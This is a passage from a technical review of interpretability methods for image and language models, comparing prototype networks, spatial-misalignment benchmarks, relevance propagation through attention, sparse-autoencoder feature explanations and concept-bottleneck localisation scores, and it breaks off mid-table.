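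Changing the hue has almost no effect on white, grey and black, which have no hue, so a hue edit can't test for whiteness. The paper describes its results for a white pelican as reasonable partly because the bird is white, but the high hue scores of some pelican prototypes more likely come from the orange beak or a colour cast in the photograph.

Tuning all five edits to shift the hidden layer equally far also affects what the scores mean. If a network hardly responded to saturation, the tuning would make the saturation edit much stronger, and saturation could then seem as important as hue. Comparing the hue scores of two prototypes is therefore safer than concluding that the network as a whole relies more on hue than on saturation.

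The local score can also differ from the network's response because it is measured at a fixed patch. Suppose the hue edit lowers the original patch's score from 2.40 to 1.10, but another patch in the edited photograph scores 1.80. ProtoPNet uses the highest patch score, so the number passed to its final layer falls by 0.60, not 1.30.

Nauta and colleagues also checked whether the global scores stay the same when computed from the test photographs. They compared the averages with a Welch t-test and took p-values below 3.5⁻¹¹ (probably meant as 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹) to confirm that there was no significant difference. But a p-value that small is evidence of a difference, because it means that the observed difference would be very unlikely if the true averages were equal.

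There is a plausible reason for the training and test scores to differ. Each prototype is an exact copy of a patch from a training photograph, and the other training patches probably lie closer to the prototypes than test patches do. The similarity score falls fastest near a distance of zero, so the same edit would lower it more for training photographs. The difference could still be too small to matter, since a test on 2,000 prototypes can detect very small effects. A large p-value wouldn't have shown agreement either, because the test compares only averages, which could be equal even if individual prototypes had completely different training and test scores. Correlating each prototype's training score with its test score, and reporting the typical gap, would answer the question better.

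### Which colour, and what kind of texture?

Knowing that colour matters doesn't tell a user which colour. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, raise the same problem for texture and respond by showing several training patches for each prototype. If all the patches are the same blue but have different shapes, the user can infer that the prototype represents that blue. Each prototype is a ball in the hidden layer, and every patch inside the ball gets the same score, so the patches shown are equally good examples by the model's scoring.

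Showing several examples helps only if they differ in the properties that don't matter. If every patch in the ball is both yellow and square, the user still can't tell which property matters. The constant score also causes saturation. The input gradient is zero inside the ball, and an edit that keeps the patch inside it has a local score of zero, however visible the change.

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) builds a model with separate branches for colour and for shape and texture. One branch receives a greyscale photograph and scores shape and texture. The other receives a colour version shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels and scores each pixel's colour separately, so it has no information about shape. The model multiplies the two scores at each position. A red foot might score 0.9 for shape and texture and 0.8 for colour, giving 0.72, and the user can see both scores. The model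 computes this split directly, so it needs no attribution method.

Pach and colleagues tested how much the species predictions depend on hue by rotating the colours at random while preserving brightness. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% for PIP-Net, another prototype model, and from 81.9% to 71.7% for LucidPPN. LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3% because the edit doesn't change its input. That is close to the full model's accuracy on the original images, so colour adds little to LucidPPN's accuracy on birds, although changing the colour can lower it considerably.

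In a study with 60 people, those who saw LucidPPN's explanations correctly predicted the model's choice between two species 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw PIP-Net's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.044), and it may not be due to the colour split alone, because LucidPPN's explanations also include a drawing that shows where each part is.

The split is incomplete. Shape and texture still share a branch, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge. The greyscale photograph also retains some colour information, because different colours have different brightness. Under their standard conversion, pure yellow becomes a light grey of 0.886 and pure blue a dark grey of 0.114. A high "shape and texture" score could therefore partly reflect the contrast between a yellow belly and a blue wing.

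### Matches that depend on compression

All these methods test properties that somebody thought of in advance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, gave ProtoPNet a cue that people hardly notice. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, at 20% quality, which leaves faint artefacts. Such a difference between species could arise by accident if their photographs came from different sources.

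Three networks trained on this mixture named 80 to 82% of the test birds correctly when photographs of the same species were compressed in the test set. With uncompressed test photographs, accuracy fell to between 45 and 50%. The two tests differed only in the photographs of half the species, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a sign of the species.

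The prototype pictures did not reveal this. In compressed photographs, the heatmaps showed sensible matches, such as one bird's head with another's. Removing the compression sharply lowered the scores of those matches and changed which prototypes ranked highest, although the photographs looked almost the same. A person who saw only the matching heads would have attributed the matches to the birds' appearance.

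The training data strongly favoured using compression as a cue, so the experiment doesn't show that compression ruins an ordinary ProtoPNet. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed each training photograph with probability one half, whatever its species, accuracy on compressed and uncompressed test photographs differed by less than 2 points. The match scores also became steadier, though some erratic changes remained. Users of property scores would benefit from adding edits for likely artefacts, because the denoising edit might have detected the compression, but the effect would have been labelled "texture".

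Hoffmann and colleagues also searched for small pixel changes, of at most 3% of the brightness range, that would move a match to an unrelated part of the picture. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the test bird's stomach. The search moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points. Such designed noise is unlikely to occur naturally, so this result is weaker evidence about everyday explanations than the compression test.

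### Why the highlighted box can be wrong

ProtoPNet draws its heatmap as if each hidden cell described only the pixels directly beneath it, but cells also carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Keep the Faith* (2023) uses a two-layer network to show that stretching the hidden grid over the picture doesn't generally reveal which pixels mattered. If each cell copies the value of its upper-left neighbour in the previous layer, then after two layers evidence from one position appears two positions lower and two to the right, and the heatmap marks the wrong place. *ProtoMask* (2025) notes that in deep networks a single cell can receive information from the entire photograph.

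This also complicates the property scores. Nauta and colleagues edit the whole photograph, so a hue change can weaken the match at the foot by changing the colour of the water around it. A high hue score therefore doesn't establish that the foot's colour mattered, even if the box is around the foot.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test the box directly:

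1. Find the prototype that best matches the photograph.
2. Stretch its heatmap over the photograph and draw the smallest box that contains the top 10% of pixels.
3. Search for changes to the pixels outside the box that weaken the match as much as possible, using projected gradient descent with 40 small steps and a limit on the total change.
4. Run the network on the altered photograph and compare the results.

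If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, nothing would change. Sacha and colleagues measure the change in four ways:

- **Location change** is 1 minus the overlap (IoU) of the old and new boxes.
- **Activation change** is the fall in the prototype's score as a share of the original score.
- **Rank change** is the increase in the number of prototypes from other species that score higher than this one.
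- **Accuracy change** is the fall in the share of birds that the model names correctly.

A box that slides sideways by a seventh of its width has a location change of 25%. If the match score falls from 2.40 to 1.80, the activation change is also 25%.

### Results for four models, and a remedy

Besides ProtoPNet, Sacha and colleagues tested three models based on it. TesNet projects each patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them, ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

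They also trained each model with a remedy that has two parts. An alignment penalty runs each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalises differences between the two heatmaps. Masking augmentation alters half of the training photographs by covering one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, or by adding noise to them. The table shows the original models and the best version of each with the remedy, averaged over three training runs:

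| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with remedy | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet with remedy | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool with remedy | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
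| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoTree with remedy | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

Pixels outside the box affected the match in all four original models. The remedy helped ProtoPNet most and ProtoPool least. A ProtoPNet built on VGG16 had an activation change of 7.0% without any remedy, compared with 23.7% for the ResNet34 version in the table. Sacha and colleagues suggest this is because each hidden cell in VGG16 draws on a smaller area of the photograph.

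TesNet's low activation change partly reflects how it calculates its scores. Suppose the same alteration moves a patch from a squared distance of 0.1 to 0.2 from the prototype in both TesNet and ProtoPNet, and all the vectors have length 1. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls from 2.40 to 1.79 (25%), while TesNet's cosine similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 (5%). TesNet's smaller location and rank changes don't have this problem, so some of its advantage is probably real. Rank changes are hard to compare with ProtoPool's, since ProtoPool shares prototypes and so has fewer that can outrank the original one.

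The alignment penalty adds about 40% to the training time because of the second run. Masking augmentation adds almost none and provides much of the benefit. By itself, it reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.8. It also raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%, higher than both versions in the table. Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy. ProtoTree's fell to 72.4% with the highest penalty setting and masking combined. Masking augmentation therefore seems sensible to try first.

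Like the worst-case measure of Raman and colleagues, this benchmark shows that pixels outside the box can change the match, not that they produced it in the original photograph. It also doesn't test equally strong changes inside the box. A 24% fall in ProtoPNet's score from changes outside the box would look modest if changes inside lowered it by 90%, but the box would be nearly useless as an explanation if they lowered it by 30%.

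### Milder changes and isolated parts

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, replace the worst-case search with mild random noise outside the box. Such noise is closer to the changes a photograph might undergo in practice, but it can easily miss a dependence that a search would find. They also replace the stretched heatmap with a map from relevance propagation.

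Their measures track the best-matching hidden cell separately from the highlighted box. If the box moves but the cell and its score stay the same, the heatmap method is the likely cause. If the cell moves too, the model's own match has changed.

The measures can disagree sharply, so reporting only one of them is risky. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) applied Sacha and colleagues' benchmark to newer models based on image transformers. For InfoDisent, the location change was 0.37% and the activation change was 0.11%, which suggests near-perfect alignment. Yet its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%, and an average of nearly 14 prototypes from other species overtook the original one. Evidently, the box and its score can stay almost the same while the altered pixels strengthen matches for the wrong species.

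The transformer version of ProtoQuant, which assigns each patch to the nearest entry in a fixed list of prototypes, had an activation change of only 0.07% and barely lost accuracy, but its location change was 20.3%. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate heatmaps, but saturation is another possible reason. The model converts similarities into probabilities with a sharp softmax, so several patches may score close to 1, and a tiny change can then decide which one ranks first. In that case, a small activation change would be poor evidence that the match depends only on the box.

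Another solution is to calculate each part's match from that part alone. *ProtoMask* cuts the photograph into segments and processes them separately, and *Keeping Parts Honest* encodes each part of the bird in isolation. The rest of the picture can then affect a part's match only through the step that sets the part's boundaries. *Keeping Parts Honest* took the five training parts nearest to each prototype and found that, across all prototypes, 99.2% of these parts came from the prototype's own species. This shows that the prototypes are specific to their species, but it doesn't show whether that is because of colour, shape or texture.

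For models that process the whole photograph, a user can combine the edits with the box test. For the red feet, they could change the hue only inside the box, and then only outside it. If the first edit lowered the score a lot and the second barely lowered it, that would be good evidence that the match depends on the colour of the feet. Recolouring the water might instead lower the score as much as recolouring the feet, which neither the heatmap nor the hue score alone would reveal.

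## Transformers: where a feature fires and what makes it fire

The boxes that prototype networks highlight can be wrong because a hidden cell also carries information from outside its own part of the picture. The problem is worse in transformers, which can move information between any two parts of the picture at every layer. CLIP ViT-L/14, an image transformer trained to match pictures with captions, splits a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches. Each patch has its own vector, or token, and one extra class token represents the whole picture.

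Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token j has a query vector Qⱼ, a key vector Kⱼ and a value vector Vⱼ. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the weight of the second token's value:

Aⱼᵢ = softmax over i of (Qⱼ · Kᵢ / √d)

Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax makes each token's weights sum to 1. The layer adds the result Oⱼ to token j.

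Suppose a picture has three patches, which show a dog, a ball and some grass, and a hidden feature stands for "pet". The values along that feature's direction are 2 for the dog, 1 for the ball and 0 for the grass. If the grass token's attention weights are 0.6 for the dog, 0.3 for the ball and 0.1 for itself, it receives 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5. The "pet" score can therefore be high on the grass, and it will peak there if the other two tokens have lower scores.

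### The "Despair" feature

Han and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, using 500 million patches from ImageNet photographs. People usually name the features an autoencoder learns by looking at the patches that activate them most strongly. This works for a feature such as "human face", which fires on faces, but the top patches of some other features are scattered across the picture with no obvious connection.

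Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), traces a feature's score at a strongly activated patch back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer to the input patches. One feature, which they call "Despair", peaked on a patch of floor in the background, but the attribution map marked some spilled pills. They report that this feature fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. A "roaring face" feature similarly needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

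To find out how common this is, they inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those whose top patches did not match the attribution map. These non-local features were rare before layer 9, and all the ones found there fired only on the class token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where some represented abstract concepts such as "three".

The 14% is a rough estimate. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. The features may not be typical, because the study used Matryoshka autoencoders, and in one common version of that design the low-numbered features represent broader concepts. The count also depends on the attribution maps being right, since a bad map would make an ordinary feature look non-local. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective.

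### Relevance propagation through attention

CaFE can use any attribution method, but Han and colleagues mainly use AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed for transformers. It is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The feature's score is the total relevance, and each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, apart from amounts that constant terms absorb. The rules are:

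1. A linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added, so Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
2. An activation function with one input and one output, such as ReLU, passes its relevance back unchanged.
3. The attention output is a sum of products AⱼᵢVᵢ. Each product receives relevance in proportion to its size, half of which goes to the attention weight and half to the value.
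4. The softmax turns inputs xᵢ into weights sᵢ. Its inputs receive Rᵢ(input) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σₖ Rₖ), where the R terms on the right are the relevance of the weights.
5. The match between a query and a key is another sum of products, so its relevance also goes half to the query and half to the key.
6. Normalisation layers, which rescale each token, pass their relevance back unchanged. A direct linear approximation would leave almost all of it in the constant term.

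In the "pet" example, the relevance of 1.5 on the grass splits into 1.2 for the dog's product and 0.3 for the ball's. Half of each goes to the value and half to the attention weight, so the dog's value and weight get 0.6 each and the ball's get 0.15 each. If the softmax inputs are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, rule 4 gives them 0.27, −0.08 and 0. The ball's number is negative because more attention to the ball would mean less to the dog, whose value is higher. Half of this relevance goes to the keys of the dog and the ball, and half goes to the grass's query.

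The final map is 0.73 for the dog, 0.11 for the ball and 0.09 for the grass, and the remaining 0.56 goes to the softmax's constant term. The map correctly gives the dog the most weight, even though the score was on the grass.

Computing one AttnLRP map takes little more than a forward and a backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method by removing patches or words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. For an image transformer's class scores, AttnLRP scored 6.19, compared with 4.71 for KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from masked inputs), 1.54 for integrated gradients and −0.04 for SmoothGrad.

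Most of AttnLRP's advantage on images may come from its noise-reducing rule for linear layers rather than its treatment of attention. An older method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues gave it the same linear-layer rule that AttnLRP uses on images. The attention rules made more difference in the language model Llama 2, where AttnLRP scored 10.93 for explaining next-word predictions on Wikipedia text and CP-LRP scored 7.85.

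### Equivalent calculations with different maps

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 24 splits into 12 for that product and 12 for the 4, so the inputs 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12. If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6.

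The softmax rule has a similar weakness. In the "pet" example, adding 1 to all three softmax inputs leaves every attention weight and the score unchanged, but it changes the map from (0.73, 0.11, 0.09) to (0.81, 0.07, 0.06).

You et al. also compared the maps with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. They used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. The correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP on a dataset of short reviews, and 0.25 and 0.26 on longer ones. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both.

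These low correlations don't prove that the maps are wrong. If a review contains both "excellent" and "wonderful", leaving out only one of them may change little, just as removing one property didn't affect detector A in the yellow-square example. When You and colleagues removed many words in order of importance, the leave-one-out ranking did worse than both forms of relevance propagation. On the longer reviews, the gap between the two removal curves was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP.

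Another objection, from *Revisiting LRP*, is that earlier forms of relevance propagation ignore the information transformers receive about the position of each patch or word, so some relevance is lost. This could matter for a feature that depends on layout, such as "sky at the top".

### Insertion and deletion tests

Insertion tests add patches to a blank input, starting with those the map ranks highest, and deletion tests remove them from the full image in the same order. The usual summary of either test is the area under the curve of recorded scores, which is roughly their average. A good map has a high insertion average and a low deletion average.

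Suppose a picture has four patches, and a simplified "Despair" feature scores 1 when both the pills and the face are present and 0 otherwise. The table compares a correct ranking with one based on where the feature fires:

| Ranking | Scores during insertion | Average | Scores during deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills, face, chair, floor | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
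| Floor, chair, face, pills | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 |

The curves also show whether the feature needs both the pills and the face or whether either is enough, while the map could look the same in both cases. If either were enough, the correct ranking would give insertion scores of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and deletion scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

Han and colleagues ran insertion tests on their autoencoder features. Across the layers, adding patches in order of attribution restored a feature's score much faster than adding them in order of activation. Attribution helped a little even for features that fire on the object they represent. AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods, ahead of integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients.

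### Is the explanation causal?

This evidence doesn't fully justify the word "causal" in the method's name. AttnLRP calculates its map from a single unaltered picture, without any intervention. The insertion test does intervene, but a few patches on a blank background look very unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on. The blank patches also still have tokens and receive a share of the attention. A score that recovers under these conditions shows that the inserted patches can raise the feature's activation, but not that they did so in the original photograph.

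A more direct test of the "Despair" claim would be to paint realistic floor over only the pills and measure the feature at the same patch. Painting over an equal area of the background would provide a control. The same edit to the frowning face would test whether the feature needs both the pills and the face.

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, the follow-up to CaFE, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) rename the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and describe its map more cautiously, as "attributional evidence". AttnLRP gives a patch one attribution for each of its hidden channels. When they need a single number per patch, they take the square root of the sum of the squared attributions, which discards their signs. A patch with attributions of 3 and −3 then scores 4.24, while one with 2 and 1 scores 2.24, even though the first pair sums to 0 and the second to 3. A bright patch in such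 a map may therefore contain as much evidence against the feature as for it.

For convolutional networks, Kim, Han and Kwak use a different calculation, which explains the whole hidden vector at one position. If the position before it contributes a vector v̂ᵢ to the total v, its share is

share of i = (v̂ᵢ · v) / (v · v)

The shares add up to 1, and repeating the step layer by layer leads back to the pixels. But if "yellow" and "striped" are both active at that position, they get the same map, because the formula uses only the total vector. Separate maps require starting the calculation from each feature's own score.

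### Tracing a feature to words

The same methods apply to text, with words or parts of words in place of patches. Achtibat and colleagues examined one hidden unit in layer 17 of Phi-1.5, a small language model. They collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most and used AttnLRP to trace the activation back to words. The map highlighted words such as "coldest", "freezing", "winter" and "January".

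They also checked how the unit affects the output. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". When they switched the unit off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model instead wrote about the "sugary treats of the candy store". This is good evidence that the two units together influence the output, but it doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't test whether "January" activated the cold unit. Replacing "January" with "July" and measuring the unit again could test that.

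The word where a text feature fires often explains only part of why it fires. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that autoencoder features tend to represent common short sequences of words, and that in later layers attention has probably gathered information from earlier words. A feature for "New York" might fire on "York" but also depend on "New".

Some features depend heavily on a small vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of each feature's total activation fell on its 30 strongest words or word parts. The share was more than half for 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A list of those words would describe much of such a feature's behaviour but not show whether the feature also needs particular words before them.

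### Explaining a few strong tokens

A probe gives every token a concept score, and most of these scores are noisy. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* shows this with an image of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The heatmaps for "animal" and "person" both highlight the dog, but only the "animal" heatmap has extremely high scores. The paper calls tokens with such scores SuperActivators.

The study also gives a theoretical reason why attention would produce them. Suppose part of a layer uses the concept both to set its attention weights and to decide what to pass on. Token i's score then changes from sᵢ to

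sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼsⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (γsᵢsⱼ)

The constants λ and γ set the strength of the effect. Suppose both are 1, ten tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2. After one step, the scores are 0.25, 1.87 and 3.62. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 1 to 1.75, and the gap between the second token and the other ten from 1 to 1.62, so a few tokens pull away from the rest. If the step is repeated enough times, attention concentrates on the extreme tokens and the relative differences between high scores disappear, but the study finds that real networks stop before this happens.

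Looking only at the highest token scores made it easier to detect whether a concept was present. On COCO photographs, with linear probes on the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the F1 score was 0.83. It was 0.67 when the study averaged the scores of all the tokens. F1 combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

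F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study then tested whether the strong tokens also lead to better attribution maps. It used nine attribution methods to explain the average cosine similarity between a picture's tokens and a target vector. It tried two targets, the usual concept vector, which is the same for every picture, and the average of the strong tokens in the picture being explained. Several of the methods have not yet appeared in this report. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the score that remains after it is applied. SHAP-IQ estimates interactions between inputs, FullGrad also counts the network's constant terms, CALM trains a model to locate the evidence, and MFABA follows gradients across a decision boundary.

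The table shows F1 against the regions that people marked, for the same Llama probes. PERSUADE is a collection of argumentative essays.

| Method | COCO, concept vector | COCO, strong tokens | PERSUADE, concept vector | PERSUADE, strong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
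| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| CALM | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| MFABA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Raw token scores | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Explaining the strong tokens matched or improved F1 for all nine methods on both datasets. Many of the gains are no larger than the measurement error, which was up to 0.04 on COCO and 0.08 on PERSUADE. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single gain, because explaining the strong tokens did at least as well in 96% of the combinations tested across the six main datasets.

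More surprisingly, plotting each token's concept score (last row) gave an F1 of 0.65 on COCO, better than any attribution method with either target. Han and colleagues found that attribution beat activation in insertion tests, but the two results are compatible. F1 measures agreement with people's labels, and a "dog" score can peak on the dog even if part of the evidence comes from its lead. On OpenSurfaces, which labels materials and surfaces, the raw scores reached only 0.31, compared with 0.68 for LIME on the strong tokens.

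The study reports insertion and deletion scores as well. For COCO they were:

| Method | Insertion, concept vector | Insertion, strong tokens | Deletion, concept vector | Deletion, strong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.397 | 0.438 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| SHAP | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| MFABA | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

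On PERSUADE, insertion scores rose from 0.109–0.132 to 0.122–0.143, and deletion scores fell from 0.016–0.022 to 0.012–0.019. These differences are consistent, but they don't clearly show that the maps are more faithful, because the tests track similarity to whichever target the map explains, and the two sets of scores use different targets. The average of a picture's own tokens probably resembles that picture more than a general concept vector does, which could raise the insertion score even if the ranking of patches were no better. The lower deletion scores are harder to explain this way.

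Changing the target also changes what the map explains. In one kitchen photograph, LIME's map for the "person" vector spread over jars and pans, while the map for the strong tokens concentrated on the person. The second map is better for finding the person, but if the "person" vector really does respond to kitchens, only the first map shows this. The comparison used only inputs that contained both the concept and at least one strong token, so it doesn't show how the maps behave when a probe fires by mistake.

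For sparse autoencoder features, the study compared the strong tokens with the class token instead. The gains were similar in size. For example, the score for integrated gradients on the Pascal photographs rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Changing a feature and redrawing the picture

As with the yellow square, a map of patches can't separate two features that depend on the same patches for different reasons, such as the colour of a wing and the density of its spots. The edits to bird photographs dealt with this by changing one property and measuring the score. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, instead change the feature and look at what happens to the picture.

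Besides the encoder that computes each feature's score z, a sparse autoencoder has a decoder, which gives each feature a direction w in the hidden layer. To alter feature k at a patch with hidden vector h, Gu and colleagues compute

h′ = h + (m − 1) × zₖ × wₖ

Setting the multiplier m to 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. Adding only the difference preserves everything in h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The edit applies to the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four. A separate network then redraws the picture from the altered vectors.

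In one example, the highest-scoring photographs suggested that a feature represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Raising the feature turned the redrawn tail white, which favours pale feathers as the explanation.

To test whether such pictures help in general, they selected 1,000 features and found five pairs of photographs for each. The two photographs in a pair looked similar to the network overall, but one activated the feature much more strongly. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, saw some evidence about the feature and had to pick that photograph. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for features from DINOv3, an image transformer:

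| Evidence shown | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| High-scoring pictures | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| High-scoring and redrawn pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-scoring pictures | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The redrawn pictures added 1 to 2 points on birds and cars, where many properties share the same region. This gain is probably not due to chance, since there were 5,000 pairs and the full set of evidence did best in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet with DINOv3, however, the redrawn pictures made the predictions worse. Adding low-scoring photographs to the high-scoring ones helped much more, by about 6 or 7 points on birds and cars, and requires no special network.

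Features of the class token need an extra step, because the redrawing network works only from patches. Gu and colleagues trace the class-token feature back to patch features with gradients. If gₚ is the gradient of the class-token feature with respect to patch p, the importance of patch feature k is

importance of k = Σₚ |zₚₖ × (gₚ · wₖ)|

This is gradient times input, applied to features instead of pixels. The result is a list of properties, which is the kind of map needed for the yellow square. If "yellow" ranked far above "square", that would suggest colour matters more, provided those patch features are named accurately. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a feature that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. Gu and colleagues restore the signs when they use the list to alter the patches. In tests on 128 class-token features, combining at least 32 patch features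 changed the intended feature more selectively than following the raw gradient.

The redrawn pictures are useful only if the edit changes the feature. For patch features, the measured score moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. For class-token features, it did so in 87.0% of cases. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limitations of the autoencoders and the redrawing network. Another possible reason is that the edit uses the decoder's direction, which may not match the encoder's, and the encoder determines what activates the feature. Before naming a feature from a redrawn picture, a user can run the picture through the original network to check that the feature's score moved as intended.

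## Ranking concept models by their maps: three methods compared

Researchers also use attribution maps to compare whole models. If one concept bottleneck model's maps fall on the named parts more often than another's, that model looks more trustworthy. *CBM-Bench*, which Alshami and colleagues published in November 2026, scores six such models this way, averaging over three training runs. All six learn from human concept labels and use a ResNet50 network.

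The models differ mainly in what they pass from the concepts to the label. The ordinary bottleneck passes concept scores, and the concept embedding model passes a vector for each concept. A "minimal" model adds a penalty on any information beyond the concept itself. The other three pass yes-or-no answers. The autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier answers. The other two, both stochastic, account for concepts that tend to occur together, either separately for each picture ("amortised") or in the same way for all pictures ("global").

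Besides CUB, the benchmark uses two datasets with outlines of object parts. PartImageNet has 24,067 pictures and 40 concepts, such as "bird wing" and "car side mirror". The Pascal-Part subset has 89 concepts and 4,737 pictures, each with a single annotated object.

### The energy pointing game

An older test, the pointing game, checks only whether a map's highest point falls on the object. *Score-CAM* (2019) replaced this with the energy-based pointing game, which counts the whole map, and used it to compare class maps with boxes drawn around objects. Alshami and colleagues apply it to concepts. Their score, EPG, is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside the annotated region, which is the localisation measure defined earlier.

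Suppose a picture consists of 100 equal cells. A dog covers 30 of them, including 10 for its head and 2 for its tail. The scores for three kinds of map are:

| Map | Score for "head" | Score for "tail" |
|---|---|---|
| Even over the whole picture | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Even over the dog | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Half on the named part, half elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that finds the dog but doesn't distinguish its parts scores five times higher for the head than for the tail. The score expected by chance is therefore lower for smaller parts, and comparing scores between datasets makes little sense without knowing the sizes of the regions.

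Coarse maps also limit the score. In a ResNet50, Grad-CAM's grid usually has 7 × 7 cells, so each covers about 2% of the picture. A car's side mirror covers 0.47% on average, so a map that marked only the correct cell would score about 0.23 at best. In Pascal-Part, 46 of the 89 concepts cover less than one cell on average. The dataset also treats left and right parts as separate concepts, so a map that marked both eyes equally and nothing else would score only about 0.5.

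### Accurate concepts, misplaced maps

The next table gives the range of scores across the six models. The last column is the average share of the picture that a region covers, which is roughly the score an even map would get.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
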